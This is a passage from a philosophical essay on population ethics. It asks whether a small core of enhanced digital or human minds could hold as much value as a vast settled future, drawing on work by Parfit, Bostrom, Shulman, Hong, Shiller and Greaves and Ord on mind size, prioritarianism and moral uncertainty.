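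Caviola and Saad asked specialists what share of all digital welfare would belong to minds with over 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare, ten years after the first digital mind. The median answer was 7.5% and the most common was zero. But some of the reasons participants gave for low estimates, such as a lack of commercial demand and the difficulty of building such minds so quickly, would matter little to a civilisation that lasts for a billion years. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) mainly counts digital minds instead of estimating their welfare, which would require predicting how future minds will work.

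### Many small minds or a few large ones

The comparison so far assumes that only the core's members are enhanced, but a civilisation that could enhance them could enhance the settlers too. If everyone's welfare rose by a factor of a million, the core's total would still trail the settlers' by the same ratio. For a core to be the best use of resources, a few large minds would have to produce more welfare than many smaller ones using the same matter and energy.

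Shulman and Bostrom say that the best size for a mind depends on whether its welfare grows faster or more slowly than the resources it needs. A few very large minds would produce the most welfare if it grows faster, and vast numbers of tiny minds would if it grows more slowly. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if minds the size of ours were ideal, unless some threshold lies near our level. Even then, the human design would probably be wasteful. Much of our brain processes detailed visual information, for example, yet blind people seem to be just as conscious as everyone else.

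We can make this more exact. Suppose that a civilisation has a fixed amount of resources *R* and gives *r* to each mind over its lifetime. It can then support *R*/*r* minds. If each has a lifetime welfare of *w*(*r*) and the critical level is *c*, the total value is

(*R*/*r*) × (*w*(*r*) − *c*).

Since *R* is fixed, the best size of mind maximizes (*w*(*r*) − *c*)/*r*. On the total view, *c* is 0, so this ratio is welfare per unit of resources.

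The answer depends on the shape of *w*. Suppose that every mind has a fixed cost *f*, which it needs before it can have any welfare at all, and that its welfare then grows as a power of whatever is left:

*w*(*r*) = (*r* − *f*)ᵖ.

Doubling a mind's welfare takes four times the spare resources if *p* is 0.5, but only twice the spare resources if *p* is 1. When *p* is below 1, larger minds spend a smaller share of their resources on fixed costs, but each extra unit of resources adds less welfare than the one before. On the total view, these two effects balance when *r* = *f*/(1 − *p*), so the best population has fewer, larger minds as *p* approaches 1.

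Suppose the core's 10 million members equally split all the hardware that could otherwise run 10³⁸ ordinary emulations. Each member then has enough hardware for 10³¹ of them. Suppose also that the fixed overhead makes the best size for a mind exactly one ordinary emulation.

| *p* | Best size of mind | Core's share of achievable value if it has all the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.33*f* | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
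| 0.5 | 2*f* | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.9 | 10*f* | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 100*f* | 0.49 |
| 0.999 | 1,000*f* | 0.93 |

Even with a whole supercluster to itself, the core scores 0.5 only if *p* is about 0.99 or more. It could do somewhat better by using some of its hardware to run a million times faster, since welfare rises almost in proportion to speed. But when *p* is 0.5, this raises its share only to about 4 × 10⁻¹³.

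We could estimate *p* from animal research. A bee has about a million neurons and a human has about 86 billion. If a bee's welfare range is 0.07 of ours, welfare has grown with roughly the 0.23 power of neuron count, and a *p* that low would be very bad for the core. But Rethink Priorities warns against relying on neuron counts alone, and comparing brains that evolved for different ways of life is weak evidence of how welfare would grow if engineers enlarged a single design. The calculation shows only that the best available figures don't support a *p* close to 1.

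### One giant mind

If *p* is above 1, each extra unit of resources adds more welfare than the last, so the best future on the total view has a single giant mind, and the reference core has too many members. With *p* at 1.1, 10 million minds sharing all the resources would have only a fifth as much welfare as one mind with all of them. With *p* at exactly 1, a single mind is still best because it incurs the fixed overhead *f* only once. The advantage is slight, though, since a mind of size 100*f* already gets 99% of the greatest possible welfare per unit of resources.

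The speed of light also limits how fast these giant minds could think. A signal between two random points in a computer the size of Jupiter would take about a quarter of a second on average, by the formula in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* That is two or three times the longest delays in a human brain, so a mind this large could think at roughly human speed, but not a million times faster. The Virgo Supercluster is about 110 million light years across, so a signal could cross a mind that filled it only about nine times in a billion years.

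A civilisation that wanted giant minds with a reasonable thinking speed might therefore build one planet-sized computer around each star, as in Bostrom's calculation, which would make 10¹³ minds. A core of 10 million minds of the same size would have a millionth of their total welfare, however far *p* was above 1. The core could do better only by moving matter or energy between stars and using it without making each mind much larger or slower. A core this small can match the best future on the total view only if welfare grows quickly with the resources a mind uses and physics allows one mind to use an enormous share of the available resources.

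In *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the arrangement of matter that produces the most value for the resources it uses might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. They expect the best arrangement to be far better than almost any other. If the sugar cube is best, a core of large, long-lived minds would waste most of its resources, however well its members lived.

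### If welfare rises with the logarithm of resources

Welfare might grow even more slowly than any of these powers. The loudness we hear rises roughly with the logarithm of a sound's intensity, so each tenfold increase in intensity adds about the same amount of loudness. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* raises the possibility that pleasure works in a similar way. Economists often make the same assumption about income. We can write this as

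*w*(*r*) = ln(*r*/*s*),

where ln is the natural logarithm and *s* is the amount of resources at which a life is neither good nor bad.

The best size is then *s* × e^(1 + *c*). On the total view, each mind should get about 2.7 times the neutral amount, for a welfare of 1. If the critical level is 3, each should get about 55 times the neutral amount, for a welfare of 4, and the ideal population is about 20 times smaller. Each further rise of 1 in the critical level divides the ideal population by about 2.7, so on this curve even a modest critical level strongly favours fewer and better lives.

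The core is the ideal population only if the critical level is very high. If the resources would support 10³⁸ minds at a critical level of zero, the best population falls to 10 million only when the level is about 71. On the same scale, someone with 100 times the neutral amount of resources has a welfare of 4.6. At a critical level of 71, a person could have 15 times that welfare and still make the world worse by existing. With the resources for 10²³ minds, the level would have to be about 37 for the best population to be 10 million, which is hardly more believable.

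On the total view, the core would hold almost none of the possible welfare if welfare rose only logarithmically with resources. If 10 million minds took over all the resources of 10³⁸ minds, each would have 10³¹ times as much as before but only about 72 times as much welfare. The core's total welfare would rise from 10⁻³¹ to 7 × 10⁻³⁰ of what the 10³⁸ minds had together.

### What theories of consciousness imply about size

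The leading theories of consciousness mainly describe which systems are conscious, and few propose a measure of how much experience a system has. None gives a value for *p*, though some offer hints.

According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a central workspace broadcasts it to many specialised processes in the brain, such as those for memory, planning and speech. Adding specialists might not add experience if the workspace stays the same size. If engineers also enlarged the workspace so that it broadcast *m* pieces of information at once to *m* specialists, and each piece needed its own link to each specialist, the system would need *m*² links. If welfare is proportional to *m* and the resources required are proportional to the number of links, *p* is only 0.5. A cleverer design might need fewer links, so this example illustrates how *p* could be low but doesn't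 estimate it.

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory is meant to measure the quantity of consciousness. Roughly, that quantity depends on how much the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. As a system gets larger, the quantity would hardly grow in some designs, but in others it could become enormous even if the system did nothing intelligent. The theory therefore allows for giant minds, but not on ordinary computer chips, since Tononi thinks their physical structure gives them almost no integrated information. Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory because it allows a system to have any amount of consciousness, regardless of whether it has the psychological abilities we associate with being conscious. They think the right theory is more likely to be close to global workspace theory, or to theories on which consciousness involves a mind representing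 its own states.

Theories of consciousness also affect how large a mind must be to have any welfare. Bostrom and Shulman note that many existing theories, taken literally, imply that extremely simple systems could be slightly conscious. The minimum size would then be tiny, and if *p* were well below 1, the best future on the total view would contain enormous numbers of very simple minds. Bostrom and Shulman suspect that these theories or interpretations may be wrong, and that a significant degree of consciousness requires a good deal of computation and complexity. That would make the ideal mind larger, but still only a few times the minimum size unless *p* is close to 1.

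One simple way to make welfare grow in proportion to size is to run many happy streams of experience side by side. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once. On this view, a giant computer could run a million such streams with a million times the computing power needed for one. But if the streams were largely unconnected, it would be natural to count them as a million minds, and the core would no longer be small. To count as one mind, the streams would have to share memories, attention or decisions, and the links between them would take up hardware that could have run more streams.

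## Whether one vast life is worth as much as many ordinary ones

Suppose engineers overcame these obstacles, and the core's 10 million enhanced minds together had as much welfare as the whole settled future. On the total view, the two futures would be equally good. But someone could accept that the totals are equal and still think it matters whether the welfare belongs to 10²³ people at a time or to 10 million.

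### The utility monster

Robert Nozick's utility monster, which gets more happiness from any resource than other people do, is the best-known case against caring only about total happiness. On the total view, it would be best if we were all "sacrificed in the monster's maw", which Nozick found unacceptable.

Parfit replies that the case doesn't test the theory. To get more happiness out of humanity's resources than billions of people could, one being would need a life millions of times as worth living as theirs, and we can't imagine such a life even dimly. People who recoil from the monster may be picturing a greedy human, who would gain very little from a billionth meal. Parfit calls the huge population in the Repugnant Conclusion another utility monster, but he thinks we can imagine it.

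This reply defends the total view against Nozick's objection, but it doesn't help the case for an enhanced core. If we can't imagine a life a million times as good as ours, a feeling that it would make up for a million ordinary lives is no more reliable than Nozick's feeling that it wouldn't. Each member of the core would need 10¹⁶ times the welfare of an ordinary happy person, which is much further from anything we know. We would have to rely on the total view itself, and much of its appeal comes from the thought that each good life is worth having whoever else exists. That thought gives us a reason to count every life, but it doesn't show that one life could count for as much as 10¹⁶ ordinary ones.

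We can say what the claim means without imagining the life from the inside. An enhanced life is *n* times as good as an ordinary happy one if a 1/*n* chance of it, with a life at zero welfare otherwise, would be exactly as good for someone as the ordinary life for certain. For a member of the core, *n* is 10¹⁶, so taking the gamble would mean giving up a happy life for a chance about as small as that of correctly guessing 53 coin tosses in a row.

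Hardly anyone would accept even slightly better odds than these. They might be making a mistake, since people handle tiny probabilities badly. But if they are right to refuse, there is a limit to how good a life can be for the person who lives it, and enhancing people can't replace having more of them on this scale. I find this a better reason for doubt than the monster. It doesn't imply a similar limit on the value of adding people, because each extra settler has a whole life of their own.

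### A century of ecstasy or an eternity of muzak

A vast amount of welfare in one life is easier to picture if the life is very long. A happy century repeated 10¹⁶ times would last about 70 million times the present age of the universe. Parfit gives a reason to doubt that such a life would be 10¹⁶ times as good as a single century. He imagines choosing between two futures. In the Century of Ecstasy, he lives for another 100 years, all of extremely high quality. In the Drab Eternity, he lives forever with nothing bad in his life, but nothing good except muzak and potatoes.

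If the welfare in a life is the sum of the welfare on each day, the Drab Eternity must be better. Even if a day of ecstasy is a thousand times as good as a drab day, the drab life overtakes the century after 100,000 years. Parfit would still choose the century. He thinks every drab day would be worth living, but that no number of them could be as good for him as the century. He compares this to John Stuart Mill's claim that human pleasures are better in quality than a pig's, and rejects Henry Sidgwick's reply that any such difference must really be one of quantity.

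If Parfit is right, we can't measure how good a life is by multiplying its length by the welfare in each moment. If a mind runs a million times faster but fills the extra years with the same modest pleasures, its life may be much less than a million times as good. But if a mind had new kinds of experience, with pleasures as far above ours as ecstasy is above muzak, a century of its life might be better for it than any number of centuries like ours.

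That would not show that it was better than any number of people with lives like ours. Rendall (2012), in *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, agrees that most of us would choose the century, but thinks we are judging each life as a whole and not ranking its pleasures. If we added a minute of great sex to every hundred years of the eternity, it would eventually contain more of that pleasure than anyone has ever had, but it would still seem drab.

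Rendall then asks what changes when different people live the good and bad parts. If you could have seventy good years followed by seventy million years in a cold sweatshop, where each day is barely worth living, you would not give up the good years to get heating, a padded chair and a radio in the sweatshop. The case is different if Robinson has the seventy good years and a million other people work in the sweatshop. He can't refuse them heating on the grounds that his good life matters more than their comfort, because they can answer that these are the only lives they have.

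An enhanced mind therefore can't justify taking resources from ordinary people by pointing out that someone who lived everyone's life in turn would approve. Rendall does allow this reasoning when everyone in each outcome is equally well off, because nobody then gains at anyone else's expense. He concludes that one good life is better than any number of sweatshop lives. But he gives this priority only to lives that are good enough over lives that are not. The settlers in the main comparison have excellent lives, so his argument would support the core only if their lives were much worse.

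### Priority for the worse off

A simple version of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the badly off, adds up the square root of each person's lifetime welfare, for lives worth living. Raising someone's welfare from 1 to 2 then adds about 0.41 to the total, while raising it from 1,000,000 to 1,000,001 adds only 0.0005.

This makes a great difference to the core. One life with a welfare of 10⁶ counts for 1,000, but a million lives with a welfare of 1 together count for 10⁶, although the total welfare is the same. The single life would need a welfare of 10¹² to match the million. In general, if one future has *n* times as many people as another, each person in the smaller one needs *n*² times as much welfare for the two futures to have equal value. The table also shows weaker and stronger kinds of priority.

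| Value of a life with welfare *w* | Factor each core member needs to match biological settlers | Factor needed to match settlers on computers |
|---|---|---|
| *w* (the total view) | 10¹⁶ | 10³¹ |
| *w* to the power 0.9 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| √*w* | 10³² | 10⁶² |
| *w* to the power 0.25 | 10⁶⁴ | 10¹²⁴ |

A mind with 10¹⁶ times our welfare was already doubtful, and one with 10³² times our welfare is far less plausible. Some prioritarians might also cap the value of a single life. If no life could be worth more than twice an ordinary good one, the core could have at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the settled future's value.

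But it isn't obvious that priority should apply to this comparison. The usual argument for it involves two existing people, one of whom has much less than the other. If a civilisation creates only enhanced minds, nobody in it is badly off, so it is hard to see why an enhanced mind's joy should count for less.

The view also makes the Repugnant Conclusion easier to reach. The reference core has 10¹⁴ lives, and at a welfare of 100 they count for 10¹⁵ on the square-root version. Drab lives at 0.01 count for 0.1 each, so 10¹⁶ of them would be just as good, whereas the total view would require 10¹⁸. A prioritarian who thinks that many ordinary lives are better than one enhanced life also has to accept that many drab lives can be better than fewer excellent ones.

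### Replacing humans with happier beings

Even prioritarians may have to approve of replacing humanity with beings that have more welfare. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten artificial beings, each with 100 times as much welfare. He starts with a world of 100 humans and replaces them one at a time, each with ten artificial beings. If each human's welfare is 1, every replacement raises total welfare by 999, raises average welfare, and raises the sum of the square roots of welfare, a prioritarian measure, by 99.

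A critical level makes no difference unless it is so high that even the new beings fall below it, in which case an empty world is best. Capping the value of a life at the best human level doesn't help either, because ten lives at the cap are better than one. If every swap is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, a world with only the new beings is better than any mixture. Of the views Hong considers, only strong person-affecting views avoid this result. They treat the two populations as incomparable, so they don't imply that replacement is worse.

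Nearly all the views lead to the same conclusion in Hong's case because his beings are both happier and more numerous than the humans. Their conclusions would differ if a single being with a welfare of 1,000 replaced 1,000 humans with a welfare of 1 each. The total would stay the same and the average would rise a thousandfold, but the sum of square roots would fall from 1,000 to about 32. Hong's argument therefore supports replacing a small core with a larger, happier population, but not replacing a large population with a few enhanced minds.

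Hong wants a theory that keeps humans around but still values only welfare. He points out that many of us would protect 100 polar bears that gain 5 units of welfare a year each, even if a shopping mall on the same land would give 1 unit a year to each of 1,000 humans. He explains that groups, like individuals, can be badly off. His theory, group prioritarianism, adds up the welfare within each group, applies a curve such as the square root to each group's total, and adds the results.

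If the artificial beings get 1,000 times as much welfare as humans from the same resources, the value of a future is

√(1000*y*) + √*x*,

where the artificial beings have *y*% of the resources and humans have *x*%. This is highest when humans have about 0.1%. That may sound tiny, but 0.1% of the reachable stars is 10¹⁹ stars. With a logarithm in place of the square root, each group should get half, however efficient the artificial beings are.

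The theory gives humans either too little protection or too much. On the square-root version, wiping out humanity and giving its share to the artificial beings lowers the value from 316.4 to 316.2, a loss of only 0.05%. On the logarithmic version, the outcome is infinitely bad if a group's welfare falls to zero. A curve between the two might give a more sensible answer, but Hong offers no independent way to choose one.

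He also has to decide which groups count. If each person is a separate group, his theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if all conscious beings form one group, it becomes the total view. Hong suggests counting groups whose membership explains large differences in welfare, but this has the strange result that oppression can increase a society's value. A society with a total welfare of 1,000 is worth 31.6 as a single group. If it began to oppress its bald members slightly, so that it had two groups with totals of 500 and 499, it would be worth 44.7.

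Hong tries to avoid rewarding oppression by saying we can't compare populations that contain different groups. But this also means that oppression that creates a new group doesn't make the world worse. Similarly, a future with only a human core is neither better nor worse than one that adds a vast population of happy artificial minds. Hong's theory may give us a reason not to abandon humans once such minds exist, but it can't show that a civilisation loses nothing by never creating them.

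Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* accepts the conclusion that Hong tries to avoid. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves if future generations lost far more than we gained, even if the same choice changed who was born. Shiller sees no good reason to treat benefits differently from harms here, so he thinks we should also accept a comparatively small loss to make future generations much better off. He concludes that once people can create artificial beings with much better lives, using fewer resources, humanity should let itself die out and leave its resources to them. He doesn't want anyone to use force. People could have artificial children instead of biological ones, who would keep the last humans company.

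One objection is that humans make the world more diverse. Shiller replies that artificial minds could be far more varied than we are, and that a civilisation could still keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities. Such a community would look much like the conscious core, but most of the value would lie in the artificial minds around it.

Shiller assumes that artificial minds can be conscious. If they can't, his argument might still support improving the core's members, because each generation could choose to have happier descendants. But he doesn't say how to weigh better lives against more lives, so someone could accept his argument and still not know whether to create ten enhanced minds or ten billion ordinary happy ones.

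### Longer lives or more lives

Arrhenius (2008), in *Life Extension versus Replacement*, compares two outcomes with the same total welfare but different numbers of people. In the first, five billion people live for 100 years, followed by another five billion who also live for 100 years. In the second, the original five billion live for 200 years and nobody replaces them. Everyone has the same welfare in each year of life.

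If a century of life is worth 100, both outcomes total 10¹². The average is twice as high with longer lives, and a critical-level view also favours them, as Mogensen pointed out. The square-root version of prioritarianism favours the shorter lives, which score 10¹¹ against 7 × 10¹⁰ for the longer ones.

Many people think the longer lives are better. Arrhenius suspects their real reason is that we shouldn't make people worse off when nobody benefits. The first five billion would lose a century of life, while their replacements would lose nothing by never existing. A critical-level view doesn't capture this reason, because it ranks the outcomes the same way even if nobody exists in both outcomes. It also favours concentrating misery in fewer people. With a critical level of 10, one person at −100 counts for −110, while two people at −50 count for −120.

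Arrhenius also examines "comparativism", which counts it against an outcome if someone in it could have been better off. Comparativism explains why we should extend the lives of people who exist either way. But it adds nothing to the total view when two outcomes contain entirely different people, as the far futures of the core and the settlers would.

Enough newcomers can also outweigh existing people's losses. Suppose ten people could each have a welfare of 10, for a total of 100, or they could have 1 each alongside 200 new people who also have 1 each, for a total of 210. Subtracting 90 for what the original ten lose leaves 120, so the outcome with more people is still better. Giving absolute priority to existing people would prevent this, but then sparing one existing person a pinprick could justify making a vast number of future lives barely worth living. Arrhenius rejects both comparativism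 and the critical-level view.

MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, sees no reason to think a society is better if fewer people share the same amount of life. Masny (2025), in *Extension and replacement*, finds little in the existing literature to fully justify preferring longer lives, but offers a new account of when they are better and applies it to both individuals and humanity as a whole. So far, the most convincing reason to extend lives is to protect people who would otherwise lose something. That could justify giving today's people very long, enhanced lives, but it doesn't show that a few such lives are as good as the many that could have existed alongside them.

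### How many minds there are

On most of these views, we can't rank two futures without knowing how many minds share the welfare. Suppose engineers could use the same hardware to build either ten separate minds with a welfare of 10 each or one connected mind with a welfare of 100.

| View | Ten minds at 10 | One mind at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 10 | 100 |
| Critical level of 5 | 50 | 95 |
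| Sum of square roots | 31.6 | 10 |

Connecting the minds makes the outcome much better on the average and critical-level views and much worse on the prioritarian one. It makes no difference on the total view, but only because we assumed that the connected mind would have a welfare of 100. If ten minds each feel a pleasure of a certain intensity, joining them might produce one mind that feels a single pleasure of the same intensity. The total then stays at 100 only if the larger mind has a greater amount of experience than each original mind, even though the experience is no more intense.

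The opposite case supports this idea. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, and some philosophers think this leaves two streams of consciousness. Each stream seems likely to be about half as large as the original, because it is hard to believe that the operation doubles the pleasure the patient can feel.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than sharing one. If they shared one, copying a brain in agony would add no suffering to object to. Bostrom also thinks the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain almost certainly occurs somewhere already. If identical brains shared one experience, nothing we did could then cause any new pain or pleasure, which is absurd.

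If Bostrom is right, a core could gain a great deal of welfare without adding any new personalities. With 10¹⁶ identical copies of each of its 10 million members, it would have 10²³ streams of experience, as many as the biological settlers. But it would be small only in its number of different lives. Someone who denied that copies add anything could still call the population small, but would have to say that the copies had added no welfare.

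Bostrom also asks when one mind becomes two. He imagines a conscious computer made of copper wires and pictures a plane running down the middle of every wire. Drawing the plane changes nothing. Someone then slides insulation into the plane and pulls the two halves apart. Pulling them apart only moves two computers that already work independently, so the second mind must appear when the insulation goes in. Before then, current blocked on one side of a wire would flow through the other side, whereas afterwards each half could respond to different inputs by itself.

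The insulation could also sometimes let signals through. Bostrom argues that in some such cases the number of experiences is fractional. Suppose a computer has one and a half streams of experience, and a full stream is worth 10. The total is 15, but we could count one person, one and a half or two. The average is then 15, 10 or 7.5, and the value with a critical level of 5 is 10, 7.5 or 5. Bostrom leaves open how many persons there are in such cases, so his argument about experiences doesn't settle which figures are right. He also discusses the philosopher Arnold Zuboff's view that there is only one person in all conscious life. If that were true, the average and total views would always agree, because the total would be divided by one.

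Minds might also overlap. In *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, Sebo treats connected minds as part of a wider inquiry into what kinds of mind could exist and how much welfare they could have. He and the philosopher Luke Roelofs have examined what happens if two people share a single pleasure or pain. This may already happen to Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins whose brains join at the thalamus, which relays sensory signals.

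If two people each have a welfare of 100, of which 10 comes from a shared pleasure, it seems natural to count that pleasure twice, for a total of 200. But if they share 99 of the 100 units, they are almost one person, and a total of 101 seems closer to the truth. Roelofs and Sebo suggest that both reactions could be right if the value of a feeling depends on the rest of the mind it belongs to. The same pleasure can then count twice if the two minds are very different, but add little the second time if they are nearly the same. A core of closely linked minds might therefore have less welfare than the sum of what its members feel.

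The error could also go the other way. Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, argues that minds blur into one another and that a large mind can contain many small ones, each conscious. A mind with a welfare of 100 that consists of ten minds with 10 each adds 100 to the total if we count at one level and 200 if we count at both. Tomasik considers several solutions to this problem and finds none promising, so he still counts the most noticeable subsystems at each level. If he is right about nested minds, a giant mind in the core might already contain an enormous population.

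### Whether a single mind could have friends

Some goods, such as friendship, require more than one mind, however we count welfare. A single giant mind would have no other conscious being to be friends with. It could perhaps divide itself into parts that surprised and cared about one another, but if the parts were independent enough to be friends, we would have good reason to count them as several minds.

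Shiller expects designers to be able to give artificial minds creativity, a sense of humour and the capacity for relationships. A solitary mind would have little use for that last capacity. If friendship is essential to the best lives, a universe with only one mind would lack something that extra pleasure might not replace.

This objection is strong against a population of one, but much weaker against a core of 10 million. Few people have more than a few hundred friends, and a community of several thousand could offer that many. A larger population does give each person more potential friends. Someone who could form the deepest kind of friendship with only one person in a million would have about ten possible friends in the core, and 10¹⁷ in the settled future. But nearly all of those 10¹⁷ would live in other solar systems, and no settler could get to know more than a handful of them.

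## Choosing a size when unsure which view is right

The best size for the core depends heavily on which view is right. If value has a low ceiling, 10 million people come close to the value of the best feasible future. On the total view, they achieve only 10⁻¹⁶ of the settled future's value. Every view has serious faults, so a careful person will have some credence, or degree of belief, in several of them.

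One simple policy is to act on whichever view seems most likely. Greaves and Ord point out in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that someone with only 10% credence in their most likely view might then choose an outcome they are 90% sure is much worse. The policy's result also depends on how we count views. Suppose someone has 40% credence in the total view and 35% in the average view. If we list two versions of the total view separately, at 20% each, the average view becomes the most likely one on the list, although the person's beliefs haven't changed.

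### Expected moral value

Greaves and Ord prefer to treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. On this approach, we find an outcome's expected moral value by multiplying its value on each view by our credence in that view and adding up the results. We then choose the outcome with the highest total.

This method gives more influence to views on which more is at stake. On the total view, every extra settler with a good life adds the same amount of value. On the average, diminishing-value and person-affecting views, settling space might make things worse, but the loss stays below a fixed limit however many settlers there are. With enough settlers, the method therefore follows the total view, even if we think that view is probably false.

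In Greaves and Ord's example, people could settle 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each. Each planet would have a tenth of the Earth's population, living half as well. Settlement would require everyone on Earth to accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century. The net gain on the total view is 100 million times as large as the net loss on a person-affecting view, so a credence of about one in 100 million in the total view is enough to favour settlement.

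For a more extreme case, suppose the settled future could exist only if all 10 million people now in the core gave up everything good in their lives. The loss on a person-affecting view is 10⁷ good lives, and the gain on the total view is 10³⁰. Settlement would have the higher expected moral value even if the total view were 10²² times less likely than the person-affecting one.

Critical-level views also keep their influence as the population grows. Greaves and Ord show that several of them together act like a single view whose critical level is the credence-weighted average of theirs. If someone divides their credence equally between the total view, which has a critical level of 0, and a view with a critical level of 10, the combined level is 5. A settled future with welfare of 9 each would be a disaster at a level of 10, but it is very good at a level of 5. With enough credence in a very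 high critical level, the combined level would rise above 9 and the same future would count as bad.

The stakes also grow with every settler on strict negative utilitarianism, though Greaves and Ord do not include that view. Suppose each life contains 100 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, and a unit of suffering is equally bad on the total view and the negative one. Each life is then worth 98 on the total view and −2 on the negative one. Settlement is best if the total view is more than about a fiftieth as likely as the negative one, and otherwise an empty world is best, so a small core is never the best compromise.

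### Whether this is fanatical

Many people will object to basing their decisions on a view they think is almost certainly false. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, illustrate the problem with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory on which the left room scores −1 and the right room −2. It has 1% credence in a theory of strict duties on which they score −10,000 and −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, even though the theory it is nearly sure of favors the left.

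Szabo and colleagues suggest ranking options by their median score, weighted by credence, and prove that this method is not fanatical. But the median ignores how much is at stake. If someone has 51% credence in a view on which settlement is slightly bad and 49% in a view on which refusing it loses nearly everything, the median method favors refusing. Szabo and colleagues also propose a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme scores before averaging and is less fanatical than expected moral value.

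Greaves and Ord agree that maximizing expected value can lead to absurd choices when probabilities are tiny. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an enormous reward for your wallet, and if the promised reward is large enough, handing the wallet over looks worthwhile however unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise. But insuring a house is sensible even when the chance of a fire is well under 1%. Greaves and Ord think an honest enquirer should give the total and critical-level views a credence of at least about 1%, which makes settling space more like buying insurance.

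This is a good reply for anyone whose credence is that high, and given how many specialists hold these views, a credence of 10⁻²⁰ would be very hard to justify. However, the method implies something close to the Repugnant Conclusion. For anyone with even the slightest credence in these views, any blissful core has a lower expected moral value than some vast population living just above the combined critical level. Greaves and Ord admit that this looks more like Pascal's mugging. They think it justifies changing how the method treats tiny probabilities, but they don't think it unreasonable to reject the method altogether.

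### Putting the views on a common scale

To add up values from different views, we need a common unit. Greaves and Ord compare four people at an average welfare of 50 with sixteen people at 25. The smaller population is better by 25 on the average view, and the larger is better by 200 on the total view, so if we give the two views equal credence, the larger population comes out better. But we could multiply every value on the average view by a million without changing how it ranks outcomes or the ratios between their values, and then the smaller population would come out better.

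Sometimes the views have enough in common to give us a unit for comparing them. Helping someone who already exists can be equally good on the total view and a person-affecting view, and the figure of one in 100 million relies on this. When views have too little in common, we need some other rule, and Greaves and Ord find that the total view may then no longer dominate.

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much the choice of scale matters. They consider three equally likely views and compare their common-sense utopia, limited to our solar system, with three other futures.

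| Future | No limits on value | Upper and lower limits | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The simplest method is to average each row, which gives the utopia a score of about 0.53. If we replace the utopia with the reference core, and assume the core scores 10⁻¹⁶ on the first view and almost 1 on the others, the average is about 0.67. On this scale, the core's score is roughly our credence in the views on which a small population is enough.

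This method assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject it because that difference depends on the size of the reachable universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If the best feasible future always scores 1, this discovery makes saving a given number of lives less than a billionth as important as before on the unlimited view, but hardly changes its importance on the limited views. It would be absurd for the unlimited view to lose its influence because the universe turned out to have more room for good lives. The same objection applies to scales fixed by the worst feasible future.

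Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that equalising variance is instead the best way to give every view equal influence. To do this, we list many possible outcomes with their probabilities, measure how widely their values vary on each view, and rescale the views so that the spread is the same for each.

Suppose that extinction has a probability of 50%, the common-sense utopia 49.99% and the best feasible future 0.01%. On the unlimited view, almost all outcomes have values near zero, so the standard deviation is only 0.01. On the limited views it is 0.4. Equalising the standard deviations makes the gap between extinction and the best future 40 times as large on the unlimited view as on the others, and the utopia's combined score falls from 0.53 to about 0.04. If the best future had a probability of 1%,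 the utopia would score about 0.26. The result depends on which outcomes we include and how likely we think they are.

A third method compares the views in pairs. The unlimited view and the view with only an upper limit seem to agree about how bad suffering is, so we multiply the unlimited view's numbers by 10,000 to make the worst feasible future equally bad on both. The two limited views seem to agree about good futures, so their numbers stay as they are. The best feasible future is then worth 10,000, 1 and 1 on the three views, and the utopia is worth 1, 0.8 and 0.8. The utopia's combined score is only about 0.0003.

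Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare two gambles. The cautious one gives a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, 5% of a near-best future and 5% of extinction. The bold one gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, 20% of extinction and 10% of a dystopia. If the views are scaled using extinction and the best future, the bold gamble is far worse than certain extinction, because the dystopia counts for so much on the third view. Equalising variance puts the cautious gamble only slightly ahead. The pairwise method strongly favours the bold one.

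They tentatively conclude that when every option is better than extinction, the unlimited view should usually have the most influence, which counts against a small core. But they note that on the unlimited view, the most important decisions would be in possible worlds with room for far more value than ours. So if we compare views across all the worlds that might exist, the unlimited view may deserve little influence in this one.

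### Dividing the resources

We could also split resources between views instead of choosing one. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting donations between the charities that different moral theories recommend, in proportion to our credence in each theory. Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* defends a similar division, in which a donor gives 60% to global health charities and 40% to helping future generations.

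Splitting resources in proportion to credence would be wasteful, because someone with 60% credence in a low ceiling would reserve 60% of the stars for a core population that needs hardly any. A better bargain would reserve a small share for the core and leave the rest for uses that matter on the total view.

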